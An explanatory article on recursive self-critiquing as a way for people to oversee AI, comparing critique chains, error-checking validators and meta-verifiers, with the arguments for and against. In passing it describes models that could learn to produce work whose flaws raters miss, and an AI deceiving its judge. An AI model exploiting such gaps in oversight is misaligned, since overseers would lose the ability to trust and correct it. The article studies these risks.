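# Critiques of critiques: recursive self-critiquing as a way to oversee AI

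## What is a critique of a critique, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Recursive self-critiquing is a proposed way for people to supervise an AI system whose work is too hard for them to judge directly. The system writes an answer, then a critique of that answer, and it may go on to critique its own critique. A person judges the last critique instead of the answer. The proposal belongs to scalable oversight, a research field that looks for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot easily judge. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes the difficulty as supervising systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand".

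### Where human feedback fails

Companies that build language models, the kind of AI behind chat assistants, use human judgment to train them. In supervised fine-tuning, people write sample replies and the model learns to imitate them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones they will prefer, and the first model is trained to score well on those predictions. Wen, Lou and colleagues note in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) that RLHF can be used on more tasks than imitation, because people may still recognise a good output when they could not produce one. But if they cannot tell good outputs from bad ones, their feedback will train the model toward something other than quality.

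Some outputs are too long to check. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) gives the examples of bugs in a large codebase and factual errors in a long essay, and warns that a model may then learn to produce work that looks good but contains errors its raters systematically miss. Other outputs require knowledge that the rater lacks. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives machine code and folded proteins as examples, along with actions whose effects appear late, such as putting a new gene into an ecosystem.

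People also miss flaws in work they are well able to judge. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), paid labelers wrote short summaries of passages and deliberately put a hard-to-detect flaw in each. Other labelers then listed everything wrong with the summaries. They had no time limit and took about ten minutes at most. Working alone, they found the planted flaw 27% of the time. When they could also read eight model-written critiques, they found it 45% of the time.

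Volume is also a problem, because AI can now produce candidate solutions to research problems faster than experts can read them, while valid solutions to hard problems remain rare. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) start from this problem in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. They ran their error-finding system on 11 research preprints from OpenAI and report mistakes in every one.

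### Answers, critiques and levels

Suppose someone asks a model the following question. A shirt costs 80 after a 20% discount; what did it cost before? The model replies that it cost 96, because adding 20% to 80 gives 96. This answer, together with its reasoning, is level 0 of a chain. (Some papers call it the response.)

A critique, or C1, is a written judgment of an answer or a pair of answers, with reasons. Suppose a model is asked for the original price of an item that costs 80 after a 20% discount, and it answers 96. Critic A objects that the model took 20% of the discounted price instead of the original price, and argues that 80 is 80% of the original, so the original was 100. Critic B defends 96 because 80 × 1.2 = 96.

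A critique of a critique, or C2, is a written judgment of the critiques one level below. The judge can decide between critics A and B without solving the problem from scratch. Here, the critics disagree about which price the 20% refers to, and the judge can settle this by calculating that 20% off 96 is 76.80, whereas the shirt cost 80. In the C2, the judge writes that A is right and gives this calculation as the reason.

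A third-order critique, or C3, does the same for C2s. One C2 might side with A for the reason just given, while another sides with B because B's multiplication contains no mistake. The writer of the C3 has to see that the multiplication is correct, since 80 × 1.2 does equal 96, but irrelevant, because the question did not ask for 120% of 80.

A "level" is a position in this chain, and the top judge is the person or model that gives the final verdict. The top judge always works one level above the texts it judges, so a person who reads critiques A and B and decides between them is producing a C2, even if the decision is a single line.

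In these definitions, a critique's reasons matter a great deal. If critic A had written only "96 is wrong", the judge would have had to work out the original price alone, and the critique would have saved no effort. The guidelines that Wen and colleagues gave participants in their experiments include an example of a poor critique, which sides with a response and names an option without saying why. The guidelines also allow a judge to reject both texts under review and argue for something else. If critic A had proposed 104, a careful judge could still have arrived at 100. This protects a chain against two mistaken critics, but only if the judge can do part of the original work.

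Research groups study judgments of judgments in different ways, so a success rate from one set-up does not carry over directly to another. For Saunders and colleagues, a critique points out a flaw in an answer, and a person then judges, yes or no, whether the critique is valid and helpful. This is about the simplest critique of a critique possible. For Wen and colleagues, each critic compares two texts from the level below and then answers the original question. For Nie and colleagues, one component proposes specific possible errors, and another decides whether each is real and whether it is serious enough to invalidate the solution.

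### Where the idea came from

The line of thought goes back at least to a 2018 paper in which Leike and colleagues, most of them then at the AI company DeepMind, proposed recursive reward modelling. A user first trains an AI agent on a task simple enough to judge unaided. That agent then helps the user judge a second agent, which is learning a harder task, and the second agent can help with a third. The paper's main example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take the user far too long, so helper agents summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, and the user rates the novel using this material.

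The scheme depends on an assumption they stated openly, that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. They made an exception for yes-or-no outputs, which may be as hard to judge as to produce, though they thought judging becomes easier than producing again if the user also demands an explanation. Most of the help they had in mind was not criticism, but one passage comes very close to the later idea. The user has to split the evaluation of a piece of work into parts and may overlook one, so one agent could propose a split and another could criticise the proposal by naming what it leaves out. They left open whether the mistakes of earlier agents would grow in later ones.

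In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI used written critiques as the form of assistance. They saw recursive reward modelling and debate (two AIs argue in turns for opposing answers before a judge) as forerunners. They trained language models to criticise summaries and to predict whether a person would find a given critique helpful. As a future direction, they suggested treating assistance itself as the task and training assistants to help train assistants, such as "critiquers of critiquers", but they did not test this.

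*The Critique of Critique* (2024) later used the phrase in another sense, to mean MetaCritique, a method for scoring the quality of critiques across four kinds of task. Such scores help researchers rank critics and pick critiques that lead to better revisions. A separate question is whether people find it easier to judge a critique than to write one. Wen and colleagues, a group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the social media company Xiaohongshu, tested this directly in 2025. They had people judge other people's work, people judge a model's work, and models judge other models' work.

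### The two hypotheses

Wen and colleagues test two claims. The first is that critiquing a critique can be easier than critiquing the original output. Their argument extends the assumption behind RLHF that checking an output is easier than producing it. If this holds in general, then checking a critique should be easier than writing one. Their example is a long mathematical proof, which is hard to review directly. A critique of the proof has already picked out the steps that matter.

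Their second claim is that this relation holds recursively, so a C3 is easier than a C2, and so on. They compare the chain to an organisation in which managers evaluate their subordinates' assessments without going through all the details themselves. If the claim is true, a person could supervise a system far beyond their own ability with enough levels of critique.

The second claim does not follow from the first. In the shirt example, the C2 was easy because critic A had already found the step in dispute. The writer of the C3 receives two more notes about that same step, which may narrow the question further or may only add reading. The first claim could well be true of proofs and exam questions while the second fails after one or two levels, so each level needs its own evidence.

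A supervisor also needs judgments to be accurate, and a judge may find it quick and comfortable to agree with a fluent critique that is wrong. Wen and colleagues recorded how long each judgment took, how confident the participants felt on a five-point scale, and how often they were right. Shorter times and higher confidence could mean either that judging had become easier or that the judges had become too trusting, and only accuracy can distinguish the two.

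### How experiments keep score

In this work, accuracy is the share of verdicts that match a known correct answer. This measure suits the exams that Wen and colleagues used because participants at every level finish by choosing one of the listed options, so their scores can be compared directly.

Accuracy is less suitable when the judge has to pass or reject a proposed solution and most solutions are bad. If only 5 of 100 proposed proofs are valid, a judge who rejects them all without reading them is 95% accurate but has rejected every valid proof. Nie and colleagues therefore keep two separate scores. The false rejection rate is the share of valid answers that the judge rejects, and the true rejection rate is the share of invalid answers that the judge rejects. (They call these the false negative rate and the true negative rate, since they count a valid answer as the positive case.) This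 judge scores 100% on both, which is the worst possible false rejection rate and the best possible true rejection rate.

Their own aim is to fix a low ceiling for the false rejection rate, for instance 5%, and then to push the true rejection rate as high as it will go. They also work out what this saves. Let p be the share of answers that are valid, F the false rejection rate and T the true rejection rate. For each valid answer that gets through, a human expert has to read on average

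1 + (1 − p)(1 − T) / (p(1 − F))

answers. If 5% of answers are valid and there is no filter at all, so that T and F are both zero, the expert reads 20 answers for each valid one. With a false rejection rate of 5% and a true rejection rate of 60%, the number falls to 9. If the true rejection rate rises to 90%, it is 3.

This lopsided aim makes sense for research, where rejecting a valid proof may mean losing a discovery, while accepting a bad one only wastes some hours of an expert's time, assuming the expert catches the mistake. In the situation that most worries people who work on scalable oversight, no one checks the top judge's decisions, and a wrong answer that passes goes straight into use or into the next round of training, so both kinds of error are serious.

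All of these scores require someone to know which answers are right, but the method is meant for cases where nobody knows. Researchers therefore choose questions with known answers and hide those answers from the judge. Anthropic's 2022 design uses tasks at which human specialists succeed, but unaided non-specialists and the general AI systems of the time fail. The specialists can say afterwards who was right, and the non-specialists stand in for future supervisors who lack the expertise to judge the answers themselves. Wen and colleagues did not let participants consult references, and in their tests of people judging a model, they used questions beyond most participants' abilities. Nie and colleagues withheld reference solutions and proof-checking software such as Lean from their verifier. They also deliberately chose fairly weak models, because the latest ones might have solved the problems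 outright.

Saunders and colleagues saw that, without an answer key, a labeler who accepts a misleading critique of a good summary looks the same as one who accepts a good critique of a poor summary. To tell these cases apart, they had people write misleading summaries and record the flaw planted in each. The writers could then check whether other people had found the flaws.

The experiments depend on questions with known answers, which limits what they can establish. Examiners have already made sure that each exam question has one correct option. Wen and colleagues motivate their work partly with tasks such as business strategy and product design, where competent people disagree about what a good answer would be. A chain of critiques that can settle an exam question has not yet been shown to work on those tasks.

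## How is a chain of critiques run, step by step?

Researchers run these chains in two main forms. In a comparative chain, each judge compares two texts from the level below. In a single-error check, the judge decides whether one specific flaw that a critic claims to have found is real.

### Comparing two texts at a time

A comparative chain starts with a question, Q. Two people, or two runs of the same model, answer it separately. Wen and colleagues, who designed this form, require the reasoning as well as the final answer, so that a critic can examine how each answerer got there:

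R(Q) → (reasoning, answer)

A critic then reads the question and both answers, R1 and R2, and writes a critique. This also consists of reasoning and an answer to Q:

C1(Q, R1, R2) → (reasoning, answer)

Another critic does the same with the same two answers and produces C1′. The judge at the next level reads everything written so far:

C2(Q, R1, R2, C1, C1′) → (reasoning, answer)

Every further level follows the same pattern:

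Cn(Q, R1, R2, C1, C1′, …, C(n−1), C(n−1)′) → (reasoning, answer)

A judge at level n therefore has 2n earlier texts to read on top of the question, or two for a C1, four for a C2 and six for a C3. Higher judges have more material, so their work can be lighter only if they can skip most of it. The guidelines for human participants encourage this. A participant at C2 or above concentrates on the two critiques directly below, looks for gaps in their reasoning, and checks them against the question, the source text and the original answers.

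In the shirt example, the price after a 20% discount is 80, and the chain now needs two answers for the original price. R1 is 96, as before, and R2 is 64, which comes from taking another 20% off 80. Critic A rejects both because they use 20% of the discounted price, and answers 100. Critic B rules out 64 because the original price must be higher than the discounted one, and settles on 96, although ruling out 64 is no evidence for 96. The C2 judge takes 20% off both 100 and 96, and sides with critic A because only 100 gives 80.

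Critic A could get to 100 only because a critic may reject both answers. Wen and colleagues suggested four patterns that participants could follow: back one text and note doubts about the other, back one and identify the errors in the other, agree with both, or reject both and argue for an alternative. They had first tried fixed templates but dropped them when participants found them inflexible.

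In the experiments where one model supervised another, the critic model did not have this freedom. It had to name the better of two texts and could not propose a third option, so critic A would have had to choose between 96 and 64. From C2 upwards, the model names the better critique instead of the better answer, so you have to trace the choices back down to find which answer the chain favours. If the C2 prefers critic B, and critic B preferred R1, the chain favours 96. When both answers are wrong, this version can only pick a wrong one.

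### Checking one alleged error

Nie and colleagues call the component that searches for errors the proposer and the one that checks them the validator. The same underlying model does both jobs unless they have trained the validator further.

The proposer splits the solution into two consecutive parts, and each part into two again, unless a part is already too small to divide. It then searches the whole solution and each part for errors, up to seven searches in all. It keeps the full problem and solution in view each time, because a step that looks unjustified in isolation may have support elsewhere. For each alleged error, it must quote the passage, or cite the whole solution if the error is general, and explain what is wrong and how it affects the result.

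The validator sees the problem, the full solution, the relevant excerpt and one alleged error. It first decides whether the error is real. It should dismiss an objection based on a misreading of the solution, a counterexample that breaks one of the problem's conditions, or a supposedly missing argument that appears elsewhere. If the error is real, the validator then decides whether it is minor or substantial. One substantial error is enough to reject the solution.

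For the answer 96, a proposer might claim that 80 × 1.2 is not 96, that the answer omits the currency, and that it takes 20% of the wrong price. The validator should find that the first problem is not real, the second is real but minor, and the third is real and substantial, so it rejects the answer.

People have to set the standard that separates minor flaws from substantial ones. Nie and colleagues wrote a different standard for each of their three sets of math problems. For olympiad problems, a missing argument that is not routine is substantial, even if the final answer is correct. For research problems, where they accepted expert proof sketches, the same gap is minor as long as the solution states the claim, gives a coherent route to it, and nobody has found a reason why the route fails. Two validators using different standards could therefore agree on what a proof leaves out and still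 return opposite verdicts.

Since the validator can be wrong, they ask it about each alleged error 16 times and count how often it answers "substantial". A solution fails if the count for any of its alleged errors reaches a threshold. In one test, they set the threshold using 100 valid solutions to other problems. To be 90% confident of a false rejection rate of at most 5%, they had to require all 16 votes. A high threshold makes sense because every extra alleged error gives the validator another chance to reject a valid solution. If the validator wrongly confirms 2% of false alarms and the proposer raises ten against a valid proof, the chance of a wrong rejection is about 18%, assuming the mistakes are independent.

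### Reviewing a whole verification

Other systems give the judge a complete verification to review. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a model receives a mathematical problem, a solution and an earlier step-by-step verification. It has to look for correct steps that the verifier marked wrong and wrong steps that the verifier marked correct.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) set a narrower task in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They trained a meta-verifier, a model that checks whether the errors a verifier reports in a proof are real and whether they justify the verifier's score. The score is 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw.

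The choice between these tasks affects how much work a judge can save. A reviewer looking for errors that the verifier missed has to go through the solution again, which the earlier verification was supposed to make unnecessary. Shao and colleagues mostly deal with missed errors by repeating the verification. When they label proofs automatically, they run several independent verifications of each proof, and the meta-verifier examines only the verifications that report a problem.

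### A new answer or a verdict on a claim

The user learns from the C2 in the shirt example that the original price was 100, but learns from the single-error check only that 96 is wrong. This is the main practical difference between the two forms, and it affects what each requires of the judge.

A comparative judge must give an answer, and may reach it without help from the critiques. If the C2 judge is good at arithmetic, a correct answer of 100 is weak evidence that critic A's note was useful. The judge's written reasons help to show what it relied on, but only its final answer is scored. A validator judges a single claim, so it is easier to see what its verdict is based on, but it cannot repair anything. Nie and colleagues instruct it not to rewrite a solution with a real error into a better one. This suits their purpose, because an expert will read whatever passes and needs to know whether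 that particular solution is correct.

The comparative form also works best when answers are short enough to match against each other. Two judges can easily see that they both chose option B, but two valid proofs of the same theorem may be hard to compare because they can have little in common.

### Counting the work

A C2 judge may do better than someone answering alone simply because the judge can draw on four texts that other people have already written. Wen and colleagues therefore measure the total effort in a chain in units of one answer, assuming that a critique at any level takes about as much effort as an answer. A C1 takes 3 units (two answers and one critique), a C2 takes 5 (two answers, two C1s and the C2 itself), and a C3 takes 7. In general, a chain that ends at level n takes 2n + 1 units.

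The total grows this slowly because both critics at each level read the same texts. If every critic judged a new pair, a C2 would take 7 units and a C3 would take 15.

Assuming that every answer and critique takes equal effort is a fair approximation for the people in these experiments, and its errors mostly overstate the effort a chain takes. On reading questions from China's college entrance exam, participants took on average 17.81 minutes to write an answer, 13.91 to write a C1 and 10.25 to write a C2. The whole chain up to C2 took about 74 minutes, roughly the time needed for four answers, but the assumption counts it as five.

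Counting texts is a cruder measure for models, because a judge that reads six earlier texts processes much more input than one that reads two. Nie and colleagues instead count tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. They estimate that their system used about 187,000 tokens per solution across 200 olympiad-style solutions, with 51,700 for splitting the solution, 43,700 for searching for errors, and 91,600 for checking the alleged errors. The proposer alleged between three and four errors per solution on average, and the validator judged each of them 16 times.

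### Two votes as baselines

The 7 units of work needed for a C3 could instead go toward several lower-level judgments, with the most common one taken as the result. Wen and colleagues use this majority vote at equal effort as a baseline and break ties at random. They say the number of votes is the work in the chain divided by the work in one lower-level judgment. The rule works for single answers, which take 1 unit each and so get seven votes. But it gives only 1.4 votes for C2s, which take 5 units each, and 2.3 votes for C1s, which take 3. They actually compare a C3 with three C2s and with five C1s.

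The numbers do add up if the votes share their lower levels. Two answers, two C1s and three C2s make seven texts, and so do two answers and five C1s. Their sampling from models fits this reading. For each question, they collected seven answers, then five C1s based on the first two answers, three C2s and one C3.

| Top of the chain | Earlier texts the judge reads | Cost of the chain, in answers | Votes at the same cost |
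|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 2 | 3 | 3 answers |
| C2 | 4 | 5 | 5 answers, or 3 C1s |
| C3 | 6 | 7 | 7 answers, 5 C1s, or 3 C2s |

Seven answers are separate attempts at the question, while the five C1s all judge the same two attempts. If both attempts contain the same tempting mistake, all five critics start from it, and a majority vote is much less useful when the voters tend to be wrong together. It is unclear whether this makes the baseline too weak. Giving each C1 a fresh pair of answers would make the votes more independent, but 7 units would then be enough for only two C1s.

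The naive vote is a baseline that takes less compute because it only counts the verdicts already in the chain. Its purpose is to detect a judge who merely follows the majority. In the shirt example, the verdicts below the C2 are 96, 64, 100 and 96, so the naive vote returns 96, and the C2 judge has to depart from that majority to reach 100. At C3, the naive vote counts six verdicts.

At C1, the naive vote has only two answers. If they agree, it returns the shared answer, and if they differ, it picks one at random. On average, it is therefore exactly as accurate as one of those answers alone. A critic who is more accurate than the vote has done better than a person answering alone, which is a low standard for someone who has read two worked solutions and can also think about the question.

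### Who fills the levels, and what the verdict is for

People can fill every level. Wen and colleagues tested this by assigning 32 participants at random across the levels, making sure that everyone worked at all of them so that the most able people were not concentrated at the top. To test people's judgment of AI, they had a model write answers and then critiques of them, and a person served only as the top judge. In their experiments without people, a model was the top judge too. This judge was sometimes smaller than the model under supervision and sometimes larger. The smaller judge stands in for a person overseeing a more capable system.

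The final verdict can serve as a decision, such as which exam option to choose or whether an expert should spend time on a proof, or as training data. In the experiments where one model supervised another, Wen and colleagues turned the final critiques into preference labels to train a reward model, the model that predicts preferences in RLHF. They then used the reward model to pick the best of several answers from the supervised model.

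Shao and colleagues use verdicts as rewards. The verifier's score for a proof is the reward for the model that wrote it, and the meta-verifier's verdict on the verifier's analysis is part of the verifier's reward. Mathematicians graded the first proofs and the first analyses by hand. Later, the researchers also used verdicts to label new proofs. If enough of the analyses that gave a proof its lowest score passed the meta-verifier's checks, the proof was labeled with that score. If no analysis found a genuine problem, it received full marks. They sent the remaining proofs to human experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human grading entirely.

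In a self-critiquing system, a mistaken label or reward changes the model that writes both the next answers and the next critiques.

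## Why might judging a critique be easier than judging the answer?

"Easier" can mean that the judge needs less time, that the judge is more often right about the critique, or that the judge is more often right about the original answer. Supervision depends on being right about the answer, and a judge can assess a critique quickly and correctly without judging the answer any more accurately.

Suppose the model answers 96 to the shirt question, and the only critique is that the answer omits the currency. The judge sees within seconds that this is true but still does not know whether the shirt cost 96. If the critic instead claims that 80 × 1.2 is not 96, the judge can do the multiplication, correctly reject the claim, and become more confident in a wrong answer.

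The value of judging critiques well depends on what the critics find. Nie and colleagues define coverage as the share of invalid solutions in which the proposer names at least one error that actually invalidates the solution. If coverage is k, and the judge confirms such an error with probability v, the judge rejects a share k × v of the invalid solutions for the right reason. With 60% coverage and a judge who confirms 95% of these errors, that share is 57%. A judge who reads the solutions unaided and spots 65% of the invalid ones does better, even if slower and less confident.

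### Searching and checking

The main argument for critiques is that checking an alleged flaw is easier than searching for one. Someone looking for a mistake in a long solution doesn't know where it is or what kind of mistake it is, but a specific critique lets them go straight to the step in question. Jan Leike, who led the 2018 work on reward modelling, gives the example of a large codebase in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People are poor at finding all the bugs in code, but if a second model points out a possible bug, they can much more easily decide whether it is one.

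Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that a Sudoku takes a long time to solve because the solver has to try many candidates, while checking a finished grid is trivial. Nie and colleagues suggest that a similar gap exists within verification, and their measurements on research-level proofs support this. They also cite earlier work in which language models often failed to find reasoning errors that they could correct once they knew where the errors were.

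An artificial task from Saunders and colleagues illustrates how a critique can be easier to judge than an answer. The question is a logical formula made of many short clauses, and the answer must set each variable to true or false so that every clause holds. To confirm an answer, a judge must check every clause, but to confirm a critique that names a failing clause, the judge only has to check that one. This difference grows with the length of the formula. Saunders and colleagues chose their artificial tasks because critiques on them are easier to evaluate than answers, so these tasks are not evidence that the same is true elsewhere.

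Judges can also learn something new from a critique. Saunders and colleagues imagine a common security hole that no human has discovered. People asked whether a program is secure would approve code containing it, and a model trained on their approvals would learn nothing about the hole. The same people might recognise it once a model described it. They could then judge the program correctly, which extra time alone might not allow.

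### When checking means redoing the work

In the original shirt example, the C2 is trivial, because taking 20% off 96 settles the dispute.

Now suppose a shop sold 400 shirts, each at its own discount, and wants to know their total original price. The model answers 41,300. Critic A writes, "I worked out all 400 prices and got 41,304." Critic B writes, "I worked out all 400 prices and also got 41,300." Both describe the same correct method, so the judge can only find out which total is right by working out all 400 prices and adding them up, which is the original problem.

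If critic A had written that shirt 212 sold for 80 after a 20% discount, and that the model entered its original price as 96 instead of 100, the judge would need only one calculation to find that the total is wrong unless another mistake cancels this one out. The disagreement is the same in both versions, but this C2 takes little work because critic A identifies a step that the judge can check separately from the rest.

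Some critiques identify a specific step and are still hard to judge, because the judge must also decide whether the error invalidates the solution. Suppose a critic objects that one step of a proof does not follow from the previous one. The judge may quickly agree, but the gap is fatal only if it can't be filled, and finding that out can mean searching for the missing argument. A counterexample is much easier to judge, because the judge only has to confirm that it satisfies the claim's conditions but not its conclusion.

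### Alleged flaws and clean verdicts

A critique that reports no flaws is harder to judge. The judge can test the claim that shirt 212 is wrong by checking one price, but confirming that there are no mistakes means checking all 400, because the critique doesn't show where a missed mistake might be. In the system built by Nie and colleagues, a solution with no proposed errors gets a rejection score of zero and passes, so the validator cannot stop it.

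A critic who finds no flaw can sometimes give the judge a complete check of the answer. If a shirt costs 80 after a 20% discount, a critic can confirm that the original price was 100 by showing that 20% off 100 is 80, and the judge needs nothing more. Proof-checking software can do the same for proofs written in a formal language. Essays, research plans and most software have no such test. Using several critics makes a missed flaw less likely, but the judge still relies on how well they search.

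Critics may also fail to report flaws because they cannot explain them. Saunders and colleagues expect the ability to explain a flaw to be no better than the ability to recognise it. Their example is that people can easily tell cats from dogs but would struggle to explain why a particular cat photo does not show a dog. Saunders and colleagues think some gap between the two abilities may remain even for mathematical proofs. A critic that cannot state its objection in a form the judge can check may give the same verdict as a critic with no objection.

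### Is checking generally easier than producing?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, disputes the more general premise in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF and debate, is optimistic about delegating work to AI, and Wentworth traces much of their disagreement to how easy it is to verify other people's work. Wentworth expects that if he researched any one of the things in his house in depth, such as his keyboard, desk or refrigerator, he would usually find flaws that he had not noticed and would have paid to avoid. Buyers do not know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix these flaws. He expects people who delegate AI safety research to AI to have the same problem.

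In an extreme case from computer science, anyone can write a program that halts, meaning it eventually stops running, but no general procedure can determine for every possible program whether it halts. One commenter on Wentworth's post explains that something similar happens in ordinary work because people writing their own code can stay within what they understand, while a reviewer has to deal with whatever someone else has written.

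One reply is that we should compare producing and checking things of similar complexity. A supervisor can reject programs that are too hard to follow instead of checking them. This is a good reply if clear solutions are available. On hard problems, though, the few valid solutions may also be hard to follow, and the supervisor would reject them.

Another reply is that checking work only has to be easier than doing it yourself. A hidden fault in a refrigerator is a reason not to delegate only if the buyer could have built a better refrigerator more easily than they could have found the fault, and almost no buyer could. But this shows only that delegation is worthwhile, and a supervisor of a powerful AI may need to know that a piece of work has no serious faults.

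The most important reply for critiques is that a correct report of a security hole can be easy to confirm even when it is very hard to tell whether a program has one. Wentworth's household example is compatible with this. He expects that he would recognise a product's faults after researching it, so the difficulty is that nobody points them out when he buys it, which a good critic could do. His argument is much stronger against verdicts that nothing is wrong, and against critics who do not know what the buyer cares about. One commenter on his post distinguishes hard-to-check work that the reviewer is unsure about, and can send back, from work that the reviewer wrongly feels sure about. The commenter considers the second kind the risky one, and thinks it is rare with a good reviewer.

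### The analogy with complexity theory

Saunders and colleagues state the search argument more formally, using complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. They model the human judge as a computer that must finish in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps can grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. They model the AI as a computer with no such limit.

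The problems that the judge can solve alone form the class P. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a proof that the judge can check in polynomial time, even if the judge can't find the proof. Co-NP contains those for which every "no" has such a proof. In the analogy, a model trained to imitate people can only learn to solve problems in P, because people have to produce the solutions themselves. A model trained on people's evaluations can learn to solve problems in NP and co-NP, because people only have to check the solutions.

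Some questions appear to have no short proof either way. Suppose a logical formula has 30 yes-or-no inputs, and the question is whether a shorter formula always gives the same result. The model proposes one. To confirm it directly, the judge would have to try every combination of inputs, which is 2³⁰, or more than a billion. But if the proposal is wrong, a critic can name a single combination for which the two formulas give different results, and the judge only has to work out each formula once. The answer to the question is "yes" if there is some answer a that survives every critique c:

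∃a ∀c: the judge finds that c is not a valid flaw in a

This puts the question at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes that starts with NP and that most theorists believe gets larger at each step. Critiques of critiques take the analogy to the third level. There must be an answer such that, for every critique of it, there is a critique of that critique, d, which the judge accepts:

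∃a ∀c ∃d: the judge finds that d refutes c

Saunders and colleagues write that, for problems at this level, one would train an assistant to critique critiques and ask people to evaluate the results. By the same reasoning, longer debates would cover even larger classes of problems.

The analogy supports a different claim from the one Wen and colleagues make. The judge's own task stays within polynomial time at every level of the hierarchy, while the range of questions the judge can settle grows. So the analogy gives a reason to think people could supervise harder work by judging critiques of critiques, but no reason to expect a C3 to take less effort than a C2.

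It also assumes that the critic will find a flaw whenever one exists. In the formulas, the answer must survive every critique, but a real judge sees only one or a few and has to trust that the critic looked for the best one. If the critic misses the one combination of inputs that shows a formula is wrong, the judge accepts the formula despite making no mistake. Saunders and colleagues point out that an AI working alone can deceive its judge, in both the theory and the analogy, and that cross-checking against a second AI can prevent this.

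### Does the difficulty keep falling?

Wen and colleagues extend the rule that checking is easier than producing from answers to critiques. Write w(n) for the difficulty of writing a text at level n and j(n) for the difficulty of judging it. If judging is always easier than writing, then j(n) < w(n). Judging a text at level n means writing a text at level n + 1, so j(n) = w(n + 1). It follows that

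w(n + 1) < w(n)

at every level, and the difficulty keeps falling.

Judging may not always be easier than writing, because the advantage depends on the writing involving a search, and writing a C2 may involve almost none. In the 400-shirt example, critic A may have had to work through hundreds of prices to find the mistake, while the C2 judge recalculates only one. A C3 judge checking the C2 has to recalculate the same price, so nearly all of the saving in work comes at C2.

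Even if the difficulty did fall at every level, it might not fall far enough. Suppose judging successive levels takes 12, 8, 6, 5 and 4.5 hours, with the saving halving each time. The time would never fall to 4 hours, so a supervisor who can spare only 3 hours could not judge any level. For recursion to extend supervision to any problem, the difficulty has to fall below the supervisor's limit after a manageable number of levels.

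Wen and colleagues also suggest that higher-order critiques make judging more manageable by gradually shifting attention from specific details to abstract principles of evaluation. In the shirt examples, the critiques instead help by directing attention to one particular calculation. Wen and colleagues describe their method as depth-first, in contrast to approaches that divide a task into many parts. This suits a disagreement about one step, but it gives the judge little reason to look at steps that neither critic has questioned.

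Wentworth has a different objection to recursion. Christiano proposed a model, HCH, in which a person does a little of the work and passes the remaining questions to AIs, which do the same until the questions are small enough to answer immediately. Wentworth thinks the delegator at each level may not know what to look for, so adding levels repeats the problem. Whether Wen and colleagues' comparison with managers is encouraging depends on how well you think large organisations work, and Wentworth thinks most are deeply dysfunctional.

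### Does comparing two critiques help?

Wen and colleagues also argue that their chain replaces absolute judgments with comparisons. A judge only has to decide which of two critiques is better, not whether one is good, and they say that people have a cognitive advantage at this. They cite two papers on comparative judgment, a method of assessing schoolwork in which examiners repeatedly pick the better of two pieces instead of giving marks.

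One of those papers, *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs, 2022), disputes the advantage of comparison, arguing that researchers often call it well established without presenting the evidence. Much of the support comes from the psychologist Donald Laming, who thought that people are better at comparisons than at absolute judgments, but not good at either. He concluded that when people have no objective basis for comparison, even slight suggestions from others can sway them. This is a serious concern for a judge choosing between two persuasive critiques on an unfamiliar subject.

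Comparative judgment tends to produce reliable rankings. In 16 exercises between 1998 and 2015, a standard measure of reliability ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, although some researchers think this measure is inflated. But in these exercises, each piece of work is compared many times and a statistical model combines the verdicts of many judges, whereas in a critique chain one judge compares one pair.

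Judges may not compare long texts at all. Leech and Chambers (2022), in *How do judges in Comparative Judgement exercises make their judgements?*, watched ten experienced examiners rank physical education exam papers in sets of four. Although the instructions told them not to re-mark the papers, nine evaluated every question or nearly every question, and three added up full marks. One of those three made no comparisons between papers and ranked them only by their totals. Leech and Chambers think the exam's many short questions may have encouraged this, and judges might form a more general impression of a longer piece of reasoning. But a judge who evaluates each critique separately and then compares the results is still making absolute judgments.

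The other paper that Wen and colleagues cite is by Ian Jones and Matthew Inglis, who later replied to Kelly and colleagues in *The validity of comparative judgement* (2023). Jones and Inglis agree that each use of the method needs testing and argue that their own tests are promising. In their tests, postgraduates who had not studied mathematics since the age of 16 compared pieces of mathematical work. Their judgments were unreliable and matched those of research mathematicians only modestly, so comparing two texts did not make up for the missing knowledge. People overseeing an AI that knows more than they do are in a similar position, except that they would also have the critics' reasons to read.

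## Is checking one alleged error measurably easier than judging the whole answer?

Nie and colleagues at Stanford University had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b judge whole solutions to research-level math problems in one test and single alleged errors in another. The model was much better at judging the alleged errors. Shao and colleagues built their meta-verifier on the expectation that checking reported issues is easier than finding them.

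The test set, FirstProof-Eval, has 94 solutions to 20 research problems. Humans labeled 59 of them invalid and 35 valid. In the first test, the model judged each solution 15 times, and the solution's score was the share of votes to reject it. In the second, the model voted 15 times on each alleged error, and the score was the share of votes that the error was substantial.

Nie and colleagues compared the scores using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen invalid solution has a higher rejection score than a randomly chosen valid one, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. The model reached 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 on alleged errors, where each pair has one substantial error and one that is minor or not real.

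### Do the two figures rank the same thing?

The rise from 0.68 to 0.90 may overstate how much better the model became at judging solutions, because the 0.90 leaves out every fatal error that the proposer missed. Those errors may also be the hardest to judge. Suppose the proposer finds the fatal error in half of the invalid solutions and raises false alarms about the rest, while the validator never makes a mistake. The validator's AUROC on alleged errors is then 1. But half of the invalid solutions get a score of zero, the same as the valid ones, so the AUROC on solutions is 0.75.

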